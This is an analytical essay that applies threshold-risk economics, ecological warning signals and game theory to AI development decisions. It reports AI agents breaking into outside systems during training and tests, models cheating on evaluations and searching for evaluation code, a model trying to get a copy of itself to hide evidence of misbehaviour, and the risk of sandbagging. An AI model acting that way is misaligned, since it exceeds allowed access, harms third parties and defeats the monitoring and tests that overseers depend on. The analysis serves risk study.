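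Misuse can be slow even when nobody steals anything. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still has to find materials, make the weapon and plan an attack, which could take months or years. Withdrawing the model partway through would cut off further help, but the person would keep what they had learned. The first months after a release are the least informative, because hardly anyone would have had time to finish such a project.

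The fourth possibility is hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and have not noticed. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the July attack and found that certain kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The evidence existed before the attack, but OpenAI recognised the pattern only afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with lessons from the incident.

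Hidden misalignment fits the models least well because the delay before harm may depend on the stock. A misaligned system with few abilities and little access might do no serious harm for years, while a more capable one might do it in a week. In Liski and Salanié's model, cutting the stock reduces the damage but doesn't postpone it. If a misaligned AI system is waiting for an opportunity, restricting its access could both reduce the damage and postpone it, which strengthens the case for retreat. But a system that behaves well only while people are watching would also produce the quiet record that lowers the legacy, so that record would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

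Because the capability frontier cannot fall, the only way to retreat in AI is to restrict how people use models. Whether Liski and Salanié's planner should press on or pull back therefore depends on the source of the danger. Internal use and hidden misalignment favour pulling back for a time, since the developer still controls the model. Stolen weights look more like the fatalistic case, since the developer can no longer restrict their use.

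Even then, the fatalistic conclusion is weaker than it appears. It would support a developer who said that dangerous weights had probably leaked already, so there was no point in holding back. But the stock-threshold model has a single catastrophe and a single threshold, while AI poses several dangers, and each needs its own legacy. A leaked AI model that can help with cyberattacks doesn't make it safe to build one that can help with new biological weapons. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of the legacy either, and a developer that wants to continue benefits from a high estimate.

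### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents make it possible to measure one kind of delay, the detection lag between an event and its discovery.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer found out | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7 to 9 days |
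| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Claude models breach three organisations | April onwards | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 led to an investigation that linked the agents to the attack the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI.

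The first sign in OpenAI's timeline came on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a system the company used for storing software. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't learn of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. About two months passed between the first note and the attack, which is roughly the pattern in Liski and Salanié's model on a small scale. Unlike the trigger in the model, which nobody can see, the warning signs were visible to some people at OpenAI.

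The Medicare case took longer. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics about it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, an agent researching medical spending first got in on June 18, OpenAI learned of this during a review in August, and it told the Australian government on September 10. The government had not noticed the breach, and in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will look into why its systems failed to detect it.

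According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and it published them on July 30. The two affected organisations that it was able to reach had not noticed anything.

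The records of the April incident had been available for about three months, and finding all three cases took two days once somebody looked. A developer can shorten this kind of delay, whereas the delay in the economic models comes from nature and the planner can't shorten it. A developer that reviews its records every week will find out sooner than one that waits for a competitor's announcement. The table probably understates the problem, since it includes only incidents that somebody has found.

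When harms are discovered late, a period with no reported harm is weaker evidence that no dangerous level has been crossed. Both economic models assume that everyone sees the catastrophe when it happens, which is reasonable for a catastrophe but not for the smaller harms that might precede one. Suppose that a crossing brings a 10% monthly chance of such a harm, and that nobody discovers the harm until three months later. One month without a reported harm then provides no evidence, and the legacy, the probability that a crossing has already happened, stays at 30%. Twelve such months provide only as much evidence as nine would without the lag, and lower the legacy to 14% instead of 11%.

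### Why a breach is not the catastrophe in the models

None of these incidents was a catastrophe as the two models define it, which is an event that causes a large, permanent loss. The damage in 2026 was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and the most serious effect Anthropic identified was access to login credentials and a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Hugging Face and the Australian government continued to operate, and the developers could change their safeguards and carry on.

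The incidents also don't show that a model has crossed a dangerous level of capability, because the way developers ran their tests contributed to them. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. They got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and a less capable model might have done the same. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though this is also the more comfortable judgement for the company. OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws, which more plausibly reflects capability, but they too were working under reduced safeguards.

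OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot". Neither economic model includes warnings, because the planner learns nothing until the catastrophe arrives, but in principle they are easy to add. Suppose the legacy has fallen to 11% after a quiet year, and then an incident occurs that is five times as likely if the developer has crossed the threshold than if it hasn't. The odds rise fivefold, which raises the legacy to 38%, higher than it was immediately after the jump. If the incident is equally likely in both cases, the legacy stays at 11%.

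Nobody has estimated that ratio for any of the 2026 incidents. It is probably close to one for a misconfigured test that a weaker model would also have exploited, and higher for an attack that relied on previously unknown security flaws. A developer that attributes every incident to its testing arrangements is in effect assuming the ratio is always one.

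## Can capability tests give warning before a crossing?

The planner in the basic stock-threshold model learns about the threshold only by surviving. AI developers can also test what a model can do before they release it. If the danger comes from people using the model, such a test comes before the crossing. If it comes from the developer's own work with the model, the test may come too late or even cause the harm. The Claude models that broke into three organisations in 2026 did so during cybersecurity tests.

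### What a test result is worth

Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. The detection rate is the chance that the test flags a dangerous model, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags a safe one.

In the earlier example, the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and levels up to 40 have proved safe. A developer has trained a model at level 52, so the chance that releasing it would cross the threshold is 12/60, or 20%. The developer's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 160 of them, along with 80 of the 800 safe models. So 160 of the 240 flagged models would be dangerous, or 67%, as would 40 of the 760 that pass, or 5.3%. If the test flagged only half of the dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, 100 of the 820 that pass would be dangerous, or 12%.

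Even the weaker test is useful. With a gain of 1 per unit and a loss of 45, releasing the model untested has an average payoff of 0.6, from an 80% chance of gaining 12 and a 20% chance of losing 45. Releasing it only if it passes has an average payoff of 6.8 with the better test and 4.1 with the weaker one.

A test also gives information much faster than waiting does. In the example of the jump from 40 to 58, the legacy started at 30% and took a year without trouble to fall to 11%. A pass on the better test would lower it from 30% to 8.7% at once, as much as 14 months without trouble would.

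A poor test does harm when a developer trusts it too much. A developer who believes a test catches 80% of dangerous models has reason to take bigger leaps. From level 40, the best single leap is 7.5 units without a test and 25 units with such a test. If the test really catches only 20%, the leap of 25 has a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe and loses 1.9 units on average, which is worse than leaping 7.5 units with no test.

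Nobody knows the detection rate of any real test for catastrophic abilities. Measuring it would require a set of models known to be dangerous, and the catastrophes that would identify them haven't happened.

### Warning signs in lakes, ice cores and beehives

Ecologists are better off, because they have records of systems that did collapse. For about twenty years they have looked for critical slowing down, in which a system near some kinds of tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Suppose a healthy fish population makes up half of any shortfall within a month, but only a tenth when it is close to collapse. The effects of each disturbance then last into the next, so successive months look more alike, and the variance of the population is about four times as large even if the weather is no more variable. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the similarity between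 successive measurements) are the standard warning signals, and ecologists can look for them without knowing where the tipping point is.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers have used such signals and reports that they performed well in most of the cases it examined. Studies that count false alarms are less favourable.

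Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested warning signals on three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank and ice-core data on an ice age. For each record they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then simulated 500 series from each. When they set the alarm to go off in 5% of the stable series, rising variance caught 25% of the coming collapses in the simulated population. In the other two cases it caught about 5%, no better than chance. To catch 90%, they had to accept false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable series, respectively. A method built on an explicit model of the collapse did better and perfectly separated the stable ice-core series from those approaching a tipping point, but it assumes the researcher has the right kind of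 model.

Real records give similar results. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review from August 2026, describes a study by Burthe and colleagues of 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. When variance was used as the warning signal, 9% of cases were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were shifts without a warning, so only about one warning in seven was right. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that most signals did no better than chance on plankton records from nine lakes. One machine-learning model detected 92% of the critical transitions in monthly data but wrongly flagged 80% of the other series. If the prior probability of a transition were 20%, a flag from that model would raise it to only 22%.

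The choice of cases may explain part of the disagreement. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings showed that researchers who study only systems known to have collapsed will find warning signals too often, even in simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance. The same caution applies to the warning signs that OpenAI overlooked before the attack on Hugging Face, which look significant because an attack followed. To know how well such signs predict an attack, someone would have to count the training runs that produced similar signs without an attack following.

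A warning signal that is sound in theory can fail in practice, as a study of beehives shows. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Its mathematical models showed critical slowing down before collapse, but in simulated data the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a single year of measurements was never enough. In the real hives, the signals predicted collapse poorly. The indicators scored between 0.32 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best indicator was simply a falling average temperature, and with only ten colonies, even its score is uncertain.

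Some collapses come without such warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, point out that a sudden shock, a chance fluctuation or a very rapid change in conditions can tip a system that hasn't slowed down. When a signal appears, it shows that the system is becoming less stable, but not when it will tip. AI developers who raise capability quickly and in jumps are closer to the rapid-change case than to the slow approach the theory assumes.

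Capability tests measure the stock directly, whereas ecologists use signals such as variance to try to measure the distance to the threshold. A test might show that a model has reached level 52 in hacking, but deciding whether 52 is dangerous requires a separate judgement about how harm happens. A test can therefore mislead because the score understates the ability or because the ability does not lead to harm in the way people expected.

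### Abilities that testers miss

A dangerous model can look safe if testers don't fully draw out its abilities. Shah and colleagues say that testers should match what a motivated attacker would do with prompting, tools and further training. They cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise a model's performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A developer that skipped those techniques would have badly underestimated the model.

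Testers can always raise the score with some further effort, so there is no natural point at which to stop. They could try harder than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. They leave open how much effort is right. They recommend testing models whose abilities are not suppressed by safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version it called "railfree".

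Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. A model that can complete an attack one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and a tester who stops there will record that the model cannot complete the attack. Thirty attempts cut the chance of missing the capability to 4%. The UK government's 32-step attack simulation is long and presumably expensive to repeat, which limits how often testers can run it.

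Even a thorough test can go out of date, because better software can improve the same model's performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two puzzle scores showed. Stelling and colleagues note that developers may then need to update their safeguards. In the example, a model that passes the test has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. If new tools have a 10% chance of making a safe model dangerous within a year, that chance rises to 14.7%, and most of the risk comes from changes after the test.

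### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in use. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. It also cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in a test or using methods that the task forbids.

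Cheating of this kind raises a score. The greater worry for detection is a model that deliberately scores low, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's account does not show GPT-5.6 Sol doing that. Shah and colleagues add that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test while keeping the ability. They see active elicitation as a partial check against this.

Sandbagging would be worse than an ordinary gap in a test because repeating the test would barely help. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a developer runs two independent tests that each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A model that passes both has only a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose 30% of dangerous models recognise both tests and deliberately underperform on them. The chance is then 10.9% after one pass and still 9.2% after two. Further tests of the same kind would not lower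 it, so the developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

METR was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see. OpenAI had monitored its own internal use of the model, caught incidents and shared them, which suggests that it would also catch more serious problems. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a test before release can't settle whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

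A clean result therefore can't by itself distinguish a safe model from one that hides its behaviour. Telling them apart takes evidence about how well the monitoring catches hidden problems.

### Three readings for one model

A test also stops being informative when the best models reach the top of its scale. If every new model gets full marks, the detection and false-alarm rates are both 100%, so a flag doesn't change the initial 20% estimated chance of danger.

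METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is close to this point. METR got three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated attempts where the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

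The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons grow sevenfold a year, as Epoch AI's index implies, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest reading would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. The middle reading has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. It is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

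The same method had worked for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged it to be on trend.

METR considers none of the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is weakest as evidence when a model has jumped ahead of it, which is also when a warning matters most.

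OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review covered confidential information and left its conclusions unchanged, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Do high scores predict harm?

A flag is useful only if the ability it detects leads to harm, and developers can rarely check that directly. For example, it would be unethical to test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Shah and colleagues describe substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about the process. Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

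Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, run without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

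Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. The benchmarks in effect gave a false alarm about beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts who write test questions know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while beginners often can't. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys hand skills better than text.

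This doesn't show that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, a result that isn't statistically significant should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

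The AI group also made more progress towards completion. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members got that far, and the group mastered cell culture (keeping cells alive through several generations) about six days sooner. If a small advantage at every stage accumulates, as it did in the calculation for the 32-step attack, better models could raise the completion rate quickly after a period of little change.

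The result may overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than in real life. But they could work only during the sessions, had only four hours of training in using AI, and in 40% of cases never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined attacker with more skill might get far more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

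Realistic tests of this kind are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models it used. A multiple-choice test takes hours and can keep up with new models, but it is a poorer guide to what people can do with them.

### Acting before proof

Developers could respond to this uncertainty by acting before they have proof. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence that models can cause them. Companies can fix most products after seeing what goes wrong, but they can't take that approach to a harm that they must never allow to happen even once.

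In the example, the developer gains 12 units by releasing a safe model and loses 45 by releasing a dangerous one. It should therefore hold the model back whenever the chance of danger is above 12/57, or 21%, even if the model is probably safe. If the loss were 1,000, it should hold back at anything above 1.2%, and even a pass on the better test, which leaves a 5.3% chance of danger, would not justify release.

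A developer can catch more dangerous models by lowering the score at which it flags a model, but this also causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the model at level 52, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same spread. The last two columns give the average value of releasing every model that passes.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a passed model is dangerous | Value if the loss is 45 | Value if the loss is 1,000 |
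|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | 20% | 0.6 | −190 |
| 80% | 10% | 5.3% | 6.8 | −31 |
| 95% | 32% | 1.8% | 6.1 | −3.4 |
| 99% | 58% | 0.6% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Holding every model back is worth 0. If the loss is 45, the developer does well with a moderate test, and lowering the cutoff to catch 99% of dangerous models gives up nearly half of the value. If the loss is 1,000, the only policy in the table that does better than releasing nothing flags more than half of all safe models. Boettiger and Hastings criticise the statistical habit of treating a false alarm as worse than a miss, because for catastrophes this means preferring an unpredicted disaster to an unnecessary warning.

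### How wide a safety margin has to be

Developers don't test a model continuously during training, so it could pass a threshold between two tests. Shah and colleagues write that developers usually address this by choosing a test result that signals the model is still some distance below the threshold, measured in effective compute or months. Stelling and colleagues argue for such margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They also want developers to specify their safeguards in advance and commit to pausing if they can't put them in place.

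The margin has to cover the progress a developer makes between tests and while it prepares safeguards. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that tests every three months and takes another three months to prepare safeguards needs a margin of 7 points. The jump from o1-mini to o1 was 6.1 points, so one new model could use up almost the whole margin. If progress were twice as fast, a developer could use up all 7 points in the three months between tests.

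Setting the margin in months would avoid that problem only if the developer could forecast the pace of progress. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as compute and research effort grow gradually. They also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, which would leave very little calendar time to react. A margin that is wide enough today could therefore become too narrow even without a sudden jump in capability.

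### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A developer that tightened its safeguards at the first announcement would start 25 days earlier than one that waited for the second. Some safeguards take months to build, so such an announcement is a poor substitute for preparing them earlier.

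A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may think the chance is 3% or 90%. Outsiders learn from the statement that the developer's tests have failed to show that the model is safe, but not how close the model is to the threshold. The developer could make the statement more useful by giving a probability or by naming the test result that would have let it rule the capability out.

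Anthropic went further in November 2026 and declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. This works like a safety margin in time, but it depends on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

One confirmed case cannot show how often precautionary declarations are wrong. A developer that declares a crossing at a 21% chance should expect about four in five declarations near that line to be wrong. If every declaration over several years proved correct, that would suggest the developer was waiting too long.

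### What false alarms cost

In the example, the better test wrongly holds back 8% of all models, each of which would have brought a gain of 12, so the average loss is nearly 1 unit per model tested. Shah and colleagues note that real safeguards can also restrict beneficial uses and slow development. Repeated false alarms could lead staff and governments to take later warnings less seriously, though this effect would be hard to measure in advance.

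The loss depends on what the developer does after a flag. Suppose the developer can release the model with safeguards that work completely but reduce its benefit by 2 units. Adding them is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2/57, or 3.5%. A model that has passed the better test still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, so it should have them too. If the only possible response is to withhold the model, the developer gives up all 12 units, and should withhold it only once the chance of danger reaches 21%.

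Proverbio and colleagues make a similar point about their unreliable beehive signals. A warning that comes a month early may still be worth having if it lets the beekeeper act in time. Treating a healthy hive costs little, but a developer that withholds a safe model for months may lose customers to a competitor that ran the same test and released its model anyway.

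## What changes when no single planner controls the stock?

A single planner would weigh the whole gain from another unit of stock against the whole expected loss from a catastrophe, but a developer keeps most of the gain from its own progress and bears only part of the loss. In the earlier example, each unit brings a gain of 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 45, the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the planner stops at 55. Suppose that five developers would each lose 9 in a catastrophe, and that whoever advances keeps the whole gain of 1. It is in each developer's interest to continue while 9/(100 − Q) is below 1, which is until the stock Q reaches 91. Starting from a stock of 40, the planner accepts a 25% chance of crossing the threshold, and the five developers accept an 85% chance.

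The usual argument that competition makes a hidden threshold more dangerous leaves out how the developers' actions combine and whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do.

### A sum or a maximum

Carbon adds up across emitters, so a tonne cut by a small country lowers the stock as much as a tonne cut by a large one. The AI frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached, so the effect of a pause depends on which developer pauses. Suppose five developers have capability scores of 58, 55, 50, 45 and 40. If the one at 40 stops for good, the frontier still rises whenever the leader advances. If the leader stops, the frontier stays at 58 only until the developer at 55 has gained 3 more units. In practice, models stay in first place for about seven weeks, so a leader that paused alone would probably delay the frontier by weeks or a few months.

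The frontier is the right measure if every system faces the same threshold. In that case a developer that reaches 50 after someone else has safely passed 58 takes no risk at all. But danger may depend on how a developer trained its system and what safeguards it uses, and then each system has its own hidden threshold. A rival's safe record offers no protection, and every developer's climb adds a separate risk. If five developers each run an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

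1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the weakest of the five developers stops, the total falls to 18.5%, so its restraint now counts as much as the leader's. With a single shared threshold, the total would be only 5%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because developers use similar methods and are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

The sum can matter for AI too. If the danger comes from smaller harms that build up and weaken institutions, everyone's use of AI adds to the same total, and the leader has no special role.

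### More holders of the same ability

A given ability spreads to more organisations and people over time. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5's record score about ten months after GPT-5 set it. By then the record was 10.5 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. The lag is therefore nine or ten months, or longer if Z.ai tuned the model to the benchmarks.

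An ability that one company controls in January could be on thousands of computers by the end of the year. Suppose that each holder has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by malice or by accident. The combined risk is about 0.5% a year with five holders and about 63% with a thousand. Once an ability spreads, the danger can rise even if frontier capabilities stop advancing, because the number of holders keeps growing.

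### Games with a shared threshold

Economists have studied what happens when several countries or firms share one threshold. In most of this work the stock is the sum of their contributions, as with carbon.

A threshold can make cooperation easier. Without one, climate policy is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by emitting more whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all cut back. If the countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and their combined cuts are just enough to avoid it, any country that cuts less triggers the catastrophe and suffers from it. Each country then wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. This is a coordination game. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that treaties can easily keep countries below a known threshold if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much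 more than it costs. If it is worth only a little more, treaties typically achieve modest cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change these results, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies normally makes cooperation collapse. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found the same pattern in an experiment.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. In one version, players knew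 the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerised spinning wheel picked it from a range centred on 150 after everyone had chosen. A group could buy only 100 chips at the lower price, so it also needed some at €1 to avoid the loss.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 that comes back. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. Buying pays if

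15/W > 0.95, or W < 15.8

assuming that the others are also doing their part. Cooperation should therefore work for a range of 10 and fail for a range of 20.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | up to €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
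| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the last row, only one group reduced its risk at all, by 7%. Before choosing, the players had made non-binding pledges about how much they would contribute. Most people kept their pledges only when it was in their interest.

Nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI capability to within a few per cent, so AI seems to belong far down the table. Climate Central reports that Barrett thinks scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about the climate to near zero either. Developers who expect to lose a great deal in a catastrophe could still cooperate, because the dividing line at 15.8 is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, and a larger loss raises it. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would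 have been at 158, and in theory even the widest range in the experiment would have allowed cooperation. However, a company can lose no more than its own value, which may be far less than a catastrophe would cost everyone else. Even a large loss doesn't guarantee cooperation, because contributing nothing remains a stable outcome if everyone expects the others to contribute nothing.

### What a safe level adds

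The students played for money only once, so no group could build on a level that had already proved safe. In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) models users who share a resource every year and can see which levels of total use have done no harm. His example is a reservoir that salt water permanently spoils if the users draw it down too far.

Users may not respect a threshold even when they know where it is. Suppose the resource holds 100 units, people value each unit equally, and a unit next year is worth 90% of a unit today. A single planner should respect any threshold that allows a total use of at least 10 units a year. Two separate users can hold to a threshold only if it allows at least about 18, and ten users only if it allows at least about 53. With more users, each one gets a smaller share of the safe amount and can grab more while the others hold back.

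Diekert finds that a cautious outcome is still possible when the threshold is unknown. The users raise their total use once and, if nothing goes wrong, stay at the new level forever. They take a single step because splitting it up would delay the benefit without reducing the risk. In the earlier example, where the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100 and levels up to 40 have proved safe, this model with the same 90% discounting gives a new level of 50 + 3.33 × the number of users.

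| Users | Total use after the step | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a planner) | 53 | 22% |
| 2 | 57 | 28% |
| 5 | 67 | 44% |
| 10 | 83 | 72% |

A larger group of users takes a bigger step because each user gets all the benefit of its own extra use but bears only part of the added risk. Each user also has less reason to test a higher level, since proving it safe benefits everyone and the user gets only a share of that benefit, but in this example that effect is too weak to offset the first.

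Diekert concludes that the sharp divide between a known and an unknown threshold disappears once the game lasts for several years. People who already have something safe and valuable are reluctant to gamble with it, even if nobody enforces an agreement. Existing AI models are also valuable, so the same reluctance could restrain their developers. But the cautious outcome depends on everyone seeing immediately whether the last step did harm. A race to grab everything is also possible, because users who expect it from the others should join in.

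### A race with a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh model the frontier as a maximum, which fits AI better than a sum. Their safety threshold, X, also rises at a known rate as safety research and institutions improve. D is the distance by which the more capable of the two firms is ahead of the threshold, and the hazard rate is

0 if D is zero or less
λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero

λ₀ is a jump at the threshold, and φ(D) is an added term that starts at zero and never falls as D grows. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

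Before any disaster, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The maximum development speed is 1, and the safety threshold rises at speed g, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). At a discount rate of r, a firm is then worth

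1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race at full speed and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them, and a firm is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The two values are equal when λ = (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the hazard reaches 0.02, or about 2% a year.

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing, so Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level follow the safety threshold. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader either waits for it or extends its lead before waiting, whichever is better for the leader.

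Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one if λ is at most (1 − g)α. The limit for racing is higher because, when a firm's rival never slows down, each unit of capability the firm gives up lowers its profit growth by α and its accumulated hazard by at most λ/(1 − g). Slowing down can therefore be worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, the limits are 2% and 5% a year. The table uses a discount rate of 12%, which makes pacing worth 10 times current yearly profit.

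| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint racing (joint pacing = 10) | Stable outcomes | Longest hidden lead time that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | racing only | none |
| 2.1% | 9.9 | racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 3% | 9.1 | racing or pacing | 3.9 years |
| 4% | 8.3 | racing or pacing | 10 years |
| 6% | 7.1 | pacing, but not permanent racing | any |

Between 2% and 5%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer to pace together, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead and gains only a short safe period. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start.

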